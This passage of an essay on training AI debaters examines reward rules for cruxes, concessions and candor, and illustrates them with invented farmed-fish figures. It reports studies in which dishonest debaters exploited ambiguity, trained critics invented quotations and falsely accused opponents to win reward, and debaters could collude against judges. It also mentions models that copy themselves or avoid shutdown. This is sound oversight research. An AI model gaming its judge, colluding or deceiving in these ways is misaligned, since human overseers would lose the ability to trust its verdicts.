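Unfortunately, this can punish a debater for giving a good answer. Suppose A loses 0.05 by raising a doubt about fish pain, but only 0.01 if it adds a sound reply. Without the reply, A gets 0.07 for the concession and comes out 0.02 ahead. With the reply, the loss falls below the threshold, so A gets nothing for the concession, ends up 0.01 behind, and would have done better to leave the reply out. Lowering the threshold makes this less likely but rewards more trivial concessions.

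### Opponents who won't agree, and sides that aren't equal

Under Rapoport's first rule, the opponent decides whether a restatement of their position is good enough. People in a friendly argument may judge this honestly, but in a zero-sum debate, debater B has an incentive to reject even a fair restatement by debater A. If B's approval raises A's score by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.05, B will object to every restatement.

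The experimenter should therefore ask people who hold B's view instead. If B still objects to A's statement of its view, B has to write its own version of the same length. The supporters then compare the two without knowing who wrote them, and B is penalized if they like A's at least as much. Supporters may also be stubborn, so the experimenter can mix in statements by other supporters and check whether the people comparing them reject those too. This works only for views that have supporters. Caplan warned that his test works poorly for highly idiosyncratic positions, and if B claims that a fish's pain counts for exactly a thousandth of a person's, there may be nobody to ask.

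False balance is a danger when one side is much weaker. Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to torture a fish for fun, and the rules require each debater to make one concession. The debater who says "wrong" must admit something. The judge sees one admission from each side, decides that the question must be closer than she thought, and lowers her confidence that it is wrong from 0.98 to 0.90 without having learned anything. A steelman can mislead her in the same way if it makes a bad position sound better than its own supporters can.

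A debater should not have to meet a quota of concessions. It should be free to say that it has nothing important to concede, and lose reward only if its opponent then produces a true and damaging point that the debater left out. When it does concede something, it should also say how much the point matters, for example that the conflicting studies leave it 70% confident that fish suffer, down from 80%. A fish biologist could check whether that change is reasonable. But nobody can check in the same way how much a debater should concede about the moral weight of a fish's pain, because people who disagree about farmed fish will also disagree about which admissions are damaging.

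## Rewarding the discovery of what the disagreement turns on

An admission damages debater A's case when the judge's answer depends on the point A admits. An experimenter could reward debaters for finding such points and showing the judge what she needs to learn, even if the answer hurts their own case.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a claim that would change a person's answer to the main question if they changed their mind about the claim. Suppose Ana thinks buying farmed fish is wrong because the fish suffer, and would drop her objection if they didn't. The claim that farmed fish suffer is then a crux for her. Ben buys farmed fish because he thinks they don't suffer, and would stop if he learned that they do, so the claim is a crux for him too. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

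The term comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which teaches reasoning techniques. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, presented it as a way for two people to work through a disagreement together:

1. Find a disagreement.
2. State it so specifically that both people agree on what would make each side right.
3. List your own cruxes separately, then look for one you share.
4. Imagine learning that you are wrong about it, and check that your answer really would change.
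5. Start again, with the crux as the new disagreement.

Step 3 is harder than it looks, because people often don't know what their opinions depend on. Sabien's handbook version of *Double Crux* mentions that CFAR developed a prerequisite class on finding one's own cruxes.

Debaters with assigned sides can't follow these steps for themselves, because no fact about fish would make A switch sides. They have to look for the judge's cruxes instead, and the experimenter needs a way to measure how good a crux is.

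### How much a claim would tell the judge

Take a judge who is undecided about farmed fish. Her credence that they suffer is 0.6. If they do, her credence that buying them is wrong is 0.7, and if they don't, it is 0.2. Overall, her credence in "wrong" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. (All the numbers about fish are again invented.)

The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is entropy. For a credence *p* it is

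H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when the judge's credence is 0.5 and zero when she is certain. A claim's informativeness is how much she can expect her entropy to fall when she learns whether the claim is true. She starts at H(0.5) = 1 bit. Learning that fish suffer would leave her with H(0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits, and learning that they don't would leave her with H(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits. On average she would have 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.72 ≈ 0.82 bits left, so the claim's informativeness is about 0.18 bits.

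| Claim | Her credence in it | "Wrong" if it is true | "Wrong" if it is false | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed fish suffer | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.18 bits |
| Farmed fish usually suffocate | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.003 bits |

The claim about suffocation is worth about a seventieth as much, because she is already nearly sure of it and neither answer would change her view much.

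To reward debaters for finding cruxes, the experimenter can have each debater nominate a claim before the speeches begin. The judge reports the credences in the table, and each debater scores the value of its own claim minus the value of its opponent's. If A nominates suffering and B nominates suffocation, A gets about +0.18 and B about −0.18. The game stays zero-sum, and the verdict does not affect these scores.

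The reward should use the expected fall in uncertainty rather than the actual one. The original fish judge has a credence of 0.8 that farmed fish suffer, and her credence in "wrong" is 0.5 if they do and 0 if they don't. Settling whether they suffer would reduce her uncertainty by 0.17 bits on average. But if A proves that they suffer, her credence in "wrong" rises from 0.40 to 0.50, which makes her slightly less certain. If the reward were based on the actual fall, A would lose reward by proving its own best point.

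Nominating a good crux doesn't settle it, so the experimenter may also want to reward debaters for informing the judge. If the judge's credence moves from *p* to *q*, the reward can be *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). This is never negative, and for a judge who updates consistently, it equals the expected information on average. With the original judge, proof of suffering would earn 0.03 bits, and proof that fish feel nothing would earn 0.74.

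### Two hundred and fifty candidate cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method on a real disagreement by running an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to test who is right. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, scholars who do this first identify exactly where they disagree, then agree on what evidence would settle the disagreement, gather it, and publish the result together.

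In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. At the start, the median probability of catastrophe was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

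Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising ones into precise questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four of these became longer questions, on which participants spent about an hour.

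For each question, a participant gave the probability of the crux and the probability of catastrophe if the crux came true. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. The fish experimenter could do the same and ask the judge one less question. If the judge's credence in "wrong" is 0.50, her credence in suffering is 0.6, and she says 0.7 for "wrong if they suffer", then her credence in "wrong if they don't suffer" must be (0.50 − 0.6 × 0.7)/0.4 = 0.2. If she had said 0.9, the result would be negative, so her answers would contradict each other, as some of the forecasters' answers did.

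The researchers then calculated two scores. Value of information is how much the answer would change one person's forecast, on average. Value of discrimination is how much closer the answer would bring two people's forecasts, on average. Both scores used logarithms, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more important than one from 15% to 18%.

Ana and Ben's disagreement shows why the second score is useful. Ana's credence that farmed fish suffer is 0.9, and Ben's is 0.2. If fish suffer, Ana's credence in "wrong" is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.7. If they don't, both have a credence of 0.1. Overall, then, Ana's credence in "wrong" is 0.73 and Ben's is 0.22, a gap of 0.51. Once they know whether fish suffer, the gap will shrink to 0.10 if fish do and to zero if they don't.

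The AI forecasters found no crux like that. One of their best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%. The best question for each individual did slightly better. For half the concerned participants, it would provide at least 5.3% of the information an infallible oracle could give them about the catastrophe, and for half the sceptics, at least 9.5%.

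By the end, the two groups' medians were 0.12% and 20%, and several people said they had changed their estimates because of outside events, such as governments taking AI more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cruxes explained so little. What happens by 2030 may reveal little about 2100, or the participants may have missed the best questions. People also read the same question differently. When asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, someone who fears AI may imagine a model that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something that only technically counts as resistance. A more basic reason is that someone who gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a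 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. If answering one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

With only 11 people on each side, much of the ranking was noise, especially among the sceptics' weaker questions. The researchers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so ordinary judges may have better cruxes. Still, a debater that claims the fish question depends on a single fact should have to show that it does.

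Several small cruxes may also together explain much of a disagreement. The study didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of answers, and adding up the separate scores could count the same information twice. If A nominates "fish suffer" and then "fish feel pain", the second claim adds almost nothing. The experimenter should score each new claim by what it adds once the judge knows the others. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested having experts organize such questions into simplified networks.

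### Narrowing a debate to one claim

Finding a crux helps only if the debate then stays on it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) found this surprisingly hard to arrange, as they report in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Their team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 running debates between people standing in for AI systems, mostly on questions from a book of physics puzzles. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

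When debaters wrote freely, the dishonest one could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask one of its own. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the truth. So the team introduced rounds that forced the debate to narrow:

1. Both debaters support their position at the same time with two to four short claims.
2. Each objects to any of the other's claims, or to how they fit together.
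3. Each concedes or challenges the objections against it.
4. The next round is only about one of the challenged objections.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

In the fish debate, A might claim that farmed fish suffer, that a meal is too small a benefit to justify the suffering, and that buying fish causes more suffering. B objects that one purchase changes nothing. A challenges this, and the next round is about how shops order fish. The debate might end with A making a claim that an economist could check, namely that a shop orders another case of twenty for every twenty fish it sells, so one purchase in twenty triggers a whole case.

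The dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguity. A might argue that farmed fish suffer and that it is wrong to pay for suffering. If B challenges the first claim, A says that "suffer" only meant reacting to injury. If B challenges the second, A says that "suffering" meant pain like ours. A can defend both claims only by switching between these meanings.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. B can question a copy of A as it was when A made the claim, before A knew which part B would attack. If the copy says that "suffer" means reacting to injury, B attacks the second claim. If the copy gives different answers when asked repeatedly, B shows them to the judge. In the idealized mathematics, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows far longer proofs. It seemed to help in practice too, though the team expected that an evasive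 debater might get around it.

Narrowing a debate to one claim works less well for ethics when the last round decides everything. A proof fails if one step fails, but a moral case often rests on several considerations that separately support the same conclusion. B could win the round about shops while the judge still thinks it is wrong to join in a cruel practice, whatever difference one purchase makes. An experimenter could instead reward whoever was right about the claim in the last round, and let the judge decide separately how much that claim matters.

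### Flaws that nobody can find

The team also had no solution for arguments so long or confusing that neither side fully understands them. A debater may be sure that an opponent's argument contains a mistake but be unable to say where, and under the rules an argument stands if no objection to it succeeds. Researchers later called these obfuscated arguments.

Barnes debated both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but she couldn't find the faulty step. The judge could have compared the two arguments as wholes, but narrowing the debate was supposed to spare judges that comparison, which they would find even harder on subjects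 they don't understand.

Guessing where an argument goes wrong rarely works. Suppose B presents a 1,024-step model of the seafood market, which implies that boycotting farmed fish kills more fish. Eight steps are wrong, but A doesn't know which. If A picks a half at random, then half of that half, and so on, the debate reaches a single step after ten rounds. The chance that this step is wrong is 8/1,024, or less than 1%. The debate about prime numbers also narrowed by halving, but there the honest debater knew which half was wrong.

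A length limit would stop the thousand-step model, but it would also block honest arguments that need to be long. The experimenter could instead withhold credit for an argument's conclusion until its author shows that independent experts can check randomly chosen steps. Such checks would catch an argument with many errors, but probably not one with eight.

### Mapping a disagreement instead of ruling on it

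A debate that can't settle a question may still show what the answer depends on. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which language models play the members of an ethics committee. Each model follows written instructions to represent a moral outlook or a stakeholder. The models make opening statements, reply to each other and vote in secret, and the system records everything so that people can trace how the arguments led to the votes.

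The test case was a shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two panels of six chose among four policies. Four members sat on both. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, and the second had a Kantian and a legal adviser. Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chances of survival and used a weighted lottery to break ties. But three of the four shared members voted differently on one panel than on the other.

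| Shared member | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Reassign ventilators as patients' chances change | Rank by chances, lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassign ventilators as patients' chances change | Rank by chances, lottery for ties |
| Disability-rights advocate | Rank by chances, lottery for ties | Rank by chances, lottery for ties |
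| Virtue ethicist | Rank by chances, lottery for ties | Allocate once, no reassignment |

The nurse changed sides after the legal adviser explained the risks of taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. The legality of doing so was therefore a crux for the nurse, but the first panel never discovered this. Anyone who saw only the two four-to-two votes would have missed it. Each panel held only one debate, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The models also sometimes cited studies that don't exist. The project's author describes ADEPT as a tool for running experiments rather than a source of authoritative answers.

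An experimenter could reward debaters for this kind of map and test it without an answer key. Suppose that, according to A's map, people's answers about whether buying farmed fish is wrong depend on whether fish suffer and whether one purchase makes a difference. New judges report their credences in those two claims, the experimenter uses the map to predict their credences that buying farmed fish is wrong, and A's reward is larger the closer the predictions are. Predicting judges' answers makes sense because the map is about what those answers depend on. But whether a judge grew up eating fish might predict her answer better than any argument, so the experimenter should accept only claims that judges, on reflection, consider reasons.

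### When the crux is a value

Suppose Ana argues with Carl, who also has a credence of 0.9 that farmed fish suffer, but thinks their suffering hardly matters. His credence in "wrong" is 0.2 if they suffer and 0.1 if they don't, which gives 0.19 overall. Ana is at 0.73, so the gap is 0.54. The gap grows to 0.60 if somebody proves that fish suffer and disappears if somebody proves that they don't. The average gap after the proof is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54, the same as before.

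Evidence about a claim can't be expected to bring two people closer when they agree on how likely the claim is and the same person would be at least as convinced as the other of "wrong" whether it turned out true or false. Their crux is how much a fish's suffering counts, which may simply be a difference in values.

Scoring claims by expected information would lead debaters to such cruxes. Suppose the undecided judge has a credence of 0.5 that a fish's pain matters as much as a dog's. If it does, the judge would have a credence of 0.9 that buying farmed fish is wrong, and if it doesn't, 0.1. Settling whether the pain matters equally would provide 0.53 bits of information about the verdict, nearly three times as much as settling whether fish suffer. But the same rule would give the highest score, a full bit, to "buying farmed fish is wrong", which doesn't advance the debate because it only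 restates the question.

The experimenter can correct for this by multiplying a claim's value by the chance that the debate will settle it. If the debate has a 5% chance of settling how much a fish's pain matters and a 30% chance of settling whether fish suffer, the first claim is worth 0.03 bits and the second 0.05. But the correction shouldn't make debaters hide the moral crux, because the judge should know that her answer depends on it, even if she has to decide it for herself. People can sometimes set aside a vague question, such as whether viruses are alive, once they understand why it has no clear answer, but a shopper at the fish counter still has to decide whether to buy the salmon.

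A judge may also learn a lot and still be undecided. Suppose the undecided judge learns that fish suffer, which raises her credence from 0.50 to 0.70, and then that her purchase makes no difference, which lowers it back to 0.50. She understands the question much better, but the debate would count as worthless if the reward were based on her final credence.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on researchers who had worked with an opponent. Of those who described whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. One researcher had learned when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. That kind of progress deserves a reward in an ethical debate, but an experimenter who rewards it has to distinguish it from several things that only resemble it.

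### False cruxes and irrelevant facts

A debater could persuade the judge that the disagreement depends on a claim the debater knows it can win. For example, fish have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. If B convinces the judge that nothing without a neocortex can suffer, her crux becomes whether fish have one, and B wins because they don't. But scientists dispute whether suffering requires a neocortex, and B has drawn her attention away from that dispute.

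The experimenter can collect the judge's conditional credences before either debater speaks and again afterwards. If a claim's value jumps from 0.01 bits to 0.40 during B's speech, B should have to defend the link between the claim and the conclusion before earning any reward for it. The experimenter can also check whether judges change their credences as much as they predicted. If they predict that proof of suffering would move them from 0.50 to 0.70, but judges who see strong evidence only move to 0.52, the claim wasn't much of a crux.

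Irrelevant novelty is easier to deal with. If a debater were rewarded for telling the judge anything she didn't know, it could earn reward by explaining how salmon find their way home by smell. The measure in bits gives no reward for this unless it changes her credence in "wrong". If the explanation makes her fonder of salmon and her credence rises, the experimenter can ask her whether she considers their sense of smell a reason for that answer.

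Other people's opinions can be highly informative without explaining anything. In the AI study, one of the most valuable questions for each group was whether people it respected would change their minds by 2030. Debater A could likewise nominate the claim "most moral philosophers who study animals think that buying farmed fish is wrong". A judge who trusts philosophers might learn more from that than from any fact about fish, but she wouldn't learn why the philosophers think so. The experimenter could exclude claims about who believes what, or score them separately.

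### Moving the judge back and forth

Rewarding a debater for moving the judge in either direction gives it an incentive to move her repeatedly. In Hubinger's market making, a trader that planned ahead could earn more reward by leading the judge away from a conclusion and back again than by giving an honest summary.

Under the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, such detours add nothing to the total score. Hanson designed the rule for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Participants take turns changing a shared forecast. Once the outcome is known, they receive, for each change they made, the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced. With the logarithmic score, this difference is ln(new probability ÷ old probability), where both are probabilities of the outcome that occurred.

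In a debate, the judge's credence after each speech can serve as the shared forecast. The table shows that trader's detour in rounded figures, on the temporary assumption that someone will reveal the right answer.

| Movement in "wrong" | Paid for size of movement | Hanson's rule if "wrong" is right | Hanson's rule if "not wrong" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | −1.10 |
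| 0.80 to 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.98 | 1.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | −0.56 |
| Total for the detour | 1.20 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Straight from 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last forecasts. The debaters earn nothing extra from the detour, even if they arrange it together. Rewarding A for moving the judge toward A's side would also remove the gain from detours, but A would then lose reward for telling her something true that helps B. Hanson's rule rewards A for moving her toward the truth, whichever side that helps.

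But it needs an outcome, and the fish question never has one. The experimenter could use the judge's credence a week later as the outcome, but she would then be rewarding debaters for predicting and shaping the judge's opinion, as market making does.

Applying the rule to each factual crux separately is better. Suppose the debaters dispute whether most of forty farms stun their fish, and the judge's credence that most do rises from 0.50 to 0.90 after B speaks. If an auditor later confirms that most do, B earns ln(0.90/0.50) ≈ 0.59. If the auditor finds the opposite, B loses ln(0.50/0.10) ≈ 1.61. To discourage debaters from wasting the judge's time on trivia, the experimenter can multiply these amounts by the claim's value in bits, calculated from the judge's credences before the debate.

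This rule also rewards the debate that left the judge with the same view she started with. She learned that fish suffer and that her purchase makes no difference, and each debater can be rewarded for its part in that once experts have confirmed the claims. Experts can't confirm or refute the claim that a fish's pain matters as much as a dog's, so the rule can't reward either debater for changing her mind about it.

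## Combining the criteria and testing them for gaming

Experts can't confirm some claims, such as claims about how much a fish's pain matters. For these, an experimenter has only indirect signs of a good argument, such as whether the judge's new opinion lasts, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the debater admits what counts against it. A debater can game any one of these, but gaming several at once is harder unless the scoring rule lets a high score on one make up for cheating on another.

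### A procedure for one question

An experimenter could handle the fish question in seven steps:

1. She sorts the claims that are likely to come up into factual and moral ones, and breaks up the mixed ones. A biologist can say how fish react to injury, but the judge has to decide whether that counts as suffering.
2. Before either debater speaks, each judge privately records her credence that buying farmed fish is wrong, and her credences in the main factual claims.
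3. The debaters argue the question four times before different judges, covering both assignments of sides and both speaking orders.
4. An auditor checks the facts, and the judges read a disclosure of each debater's methods. A debater fails if it made a false claim that mattered or used a hidden method that the judges disapprove of.
5. The judges and the experimenter score the debaters that passed on argument quality, cruxes and candor.
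6. A week later, the judges report their credences again, and so does a control group that read no debate.
7. The experimenter audits a sample of debates and keeps the results out of the reward.

Switching sides matters because one side may be easier to argue. Suppose two systems, X and Y, are each scored by the judges' final credence in their side. (All the numbers about fish are again invented.) X argues "wrong" and gets 0.60 to Y's 0.40. When they switch sides, Y gets 0.70 and X gets 0.30. X won the first debate, but Y's average is 0.55 and X's is 0.45. In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, so the experimenter can instead compare each debater with others that argued the same side.

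To offset the effect of speaking order, Irving and colleagues considered having one judge read both debates and decide who did better overall, which would double the judge's reading. They also considered a handicap, like the 6.5 points that the second player gets in Go, but didn't know how to get judges to give such fine-grained scores.

The conditions in step 4 should allow some errors. If every false statement meant failure, debaters would stop making factual claims or make them too vague to check. A debater should fail only if judges relied on its false claim and it didn't withdraw the claim when its opponent challenged it. As with disapproved tactics, the penalty must be much larger than the gain. If the auditor checks one debate in ten and finds four out of five false claims in those debates, she catches 8% of all false claims. A false claim worth 0.05 then needs a penalty of more than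 about 0.58, so a penalty of 1 would be enough.

The whole procedure takes 72 judges, 18 for each of the four debates. If each judge spends 11 minutes on the debate, as in the COVID-19 experiment, and one minute on the follow-up, a single question takes more than 14 hours of people's time. That is too much time to spend on every question, so the experimenter could run the procedure only on a sample and use a model to predict the scores on the rest.

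### Adding up the score sheet

Suppose both debaters pass step 4 and get the scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both can score well on retained change because the experimenter measures it separately for each debater, by withholding that debater's speeches from some judges and measuring how much difference the speeches still make after a week.

| Criterion | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
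| Retained change in view | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Argument quality | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Finding cruxes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Candor | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The winner depends on how the experimenter combines the scores.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.25 on each score | 0.50 | 0.675 | B |
| Weight of 0.7 on retained change, 0.1 on each other score | 0.68 | 0.57 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.50 | B |
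| At least 0.25 on every score, then retained change alone | Fails | 0.50 | B |

If the other three scores share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever retained change has more than about 53% of the weight. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much the experimenter values a lasting effect compared with candor. She should at least choose the weights before she reads any transcripts and check whether slightly different weights would change the winner.

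A weighted sum lets debaters trade one score for another. Under the second rule, A could drop its candor score from 0.2 to zero and make up the loss by raising its retained change score by 0.03. Debaters will learn to make such trades in training. The scores also overlap. People who rated short written arguments tended to give similar scores for soundness and persuasiveness, so equal weights on retained change and quality may really put half the weight on persuasion.

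Pass-or-fail conditions prevent such trades, but they give a debater no reason to do better than pass, and a small change in the threshold can change the result. If the last rule required only 0.2 on every score, A would pass and win 0.8 to 0.5. These conditions work best for criteria with a natural dividing line, such as whether a claim is true or false.

The lowest-score rule gives A a reason to work on its candor, since improving anything else won't raise its overall score. But it also makes the result depend most on whichever score is least reliable. Suppose a debater deserves 0.6 on all four criteria, and measurement errors are typically 0.1. Its lowest score will average about 0.50, the same as that of a debater who deserves 0.5 on one criterion and 0.9 on the others. The rule also assumes that the scales are comparable, but 0.3 for cruxes might be excellent if nobody ever gets more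 than 0.4.

The experimenter could use each of the three rules for a different job. She would fail debaters for false facts or hidden methods, use a weighted sum to set the reward among those that pass, and read the transcript herself when the score on any criterion is very low.

### When both debaters can gain

With equal weights, the two rewards add up to 1.175. In another debate the total might be 0.6 or 1.8, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the debaters can gain by cooperating against the judge. Suppose each ignores the weakest part of the other's argument, and both quality scores rise from 0.7 to 0.9. Each debater gains 0.05, and the judge learns less. They don't need to plan this. If A doesn't challenge a bad claim in the first round and B does the same in the second, both rewards rise and training makes both choices more likely.

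Debaters could also make deals across debates. Irving and colleagues point out that remembering earlier debates doesn't change the best strategy in a zero-sum game, because a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately. But if both debaters can gain, a debater might go easy on its opponent now in return for the same treatment in a later debate.

The case for self-play also weakens once the game stops being zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player the same expected reward, so neither debater gains by settling into a different one. A game that isn't zero-sum may have one equilibrium in which the debaters expose each other's mistakes and another in which they keep quiet about them, and the second may give both debaters a higher reward.

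The simplest fix is to set each debater's reward to its own score minus its opponent's. With equal weights, A gets −0.175 and B gets +0.175. The debaters then gain nothing by ignoring each other's mistakes, and either can gain by pointing them out. If A attacks B's weak claim and B's quality score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, A's reward rises by 0.05. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar scheme, in which the judge gives one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other gets the opposite. Unlike a simple win or loss, this also discourages a losing debater from gambling on a wild argument.

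One drawback of this repair is that two debaters that score 0.2 on everything get the same reward as two that score 0.9. Another is that each can gain by making the other look worse. The penalty for failing still gives each debater a reason to be honest. If both lie and fail, the penalties cancel out, but either could have gained 1 by being honest while the other failed.

Some researchers would rather have debaters cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes that both debaters try to reduce uncertainty about the right answer. They would fill gaps in each other's arguments, point out possible faults in their own, and support claims with quotations that a program checks word for word. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that breaking disagreements into simple, checkable cruxes raised judges'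 accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions.

That is promising for the factual half of the fish question. On the moral half, an experimenter can't reward debaters for reducing uncertainty about the right answer, because she doesn't know what it is. If she rewards them for making the judge more certain, they can earn the reward by agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Two experiments with answer keys

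In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The table shows the best accuracy each kind of training reached on problems held back for testing.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
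| Judge who also reads a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the size of the gain for tasks without answers, because the experimenter wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. The critic kept this judge reliable for longer, and letting the first debater reply to the critic helped further. But the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem, and the replies used capital letters and accusations. The answer key in mathematics showed that training was still helping, but an experimenter running a debate about fish would see the same behavior without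 knowing whether the verdicts were improving.

Instructions didn't make the critic fairer. The researchers told one version to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both nitpicked in the same way because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Telling debaters to be fair about farmed fish would probably fail too if the reward favored unfairness.

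Kenton and colleagues describe a similar but less successful experiment by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They suspect the results differed because the model could already solve most of the problems.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate, so that they could be better used as rewards. They didn't train any models on those verdicts. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second copy of the model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. They measured the judge's performance using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight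 to recognizing right and wrong answers. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
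| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdicts, though they might still matter in training.

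Success on these tasks is limited evidence about ethical questions. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge before using debate, but nobody can run that test on how much a fish's pain matters. Kenton and colleagues warn that flattery and plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound reasoning when there is no objective answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 analysis of using AI for safety research, adds that debate may not work on tasks without clear standards because it has no good way to combine overlapping evidence. Most moral cases involve overlapping considerations, such as a fish's pain and its interest in avoiding pain.

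Human judges in earlier studies may also have had an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed research on simple ways of supervising AI and found that people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't.

### Judges who repeat the same mistake

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), who sketched a safety argument for debate, expect judges' random errors to average out over training. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 10% of debates, the right side still earns more on average. The researchers worry about systematic errors. For example, a judge who always discounts arguments about animals will push training in the same direction every time.

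Even rare systematic errors by judges can end up deciding most debates. Suppose judges are wrong about only 2% of the moral questions that people ordinarily ask, mostly ones about unfamiliar animals. A debater defending a bad position has an incentive to steer toward those questions. If training teaches debaters to make 60% of debates depend on them, judges will be wrong most of the time, even though their judgment on each question hasn't changed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI-generated research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), where training pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

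Irving ran into this problem with his own remedy, which lets the debater attacking a claim overwrite a small fraction ε of human answers. If that fraction is measured over the questions people normally ask, trained debaters may end up debating very different ones. An experimenter can at least see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, so she can measure the share of debates that end on unfamiliar animals and check whether it grows.

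To enforce the limit, Irving borrows cross-examination and asks a copy of the attacking debater, frozen before the argument starts, which human answers it would reject. If ε is 2%, the experimenter could show the copy 1,000 ordinary questions and expect it to reject the human answers to about 20 at most.

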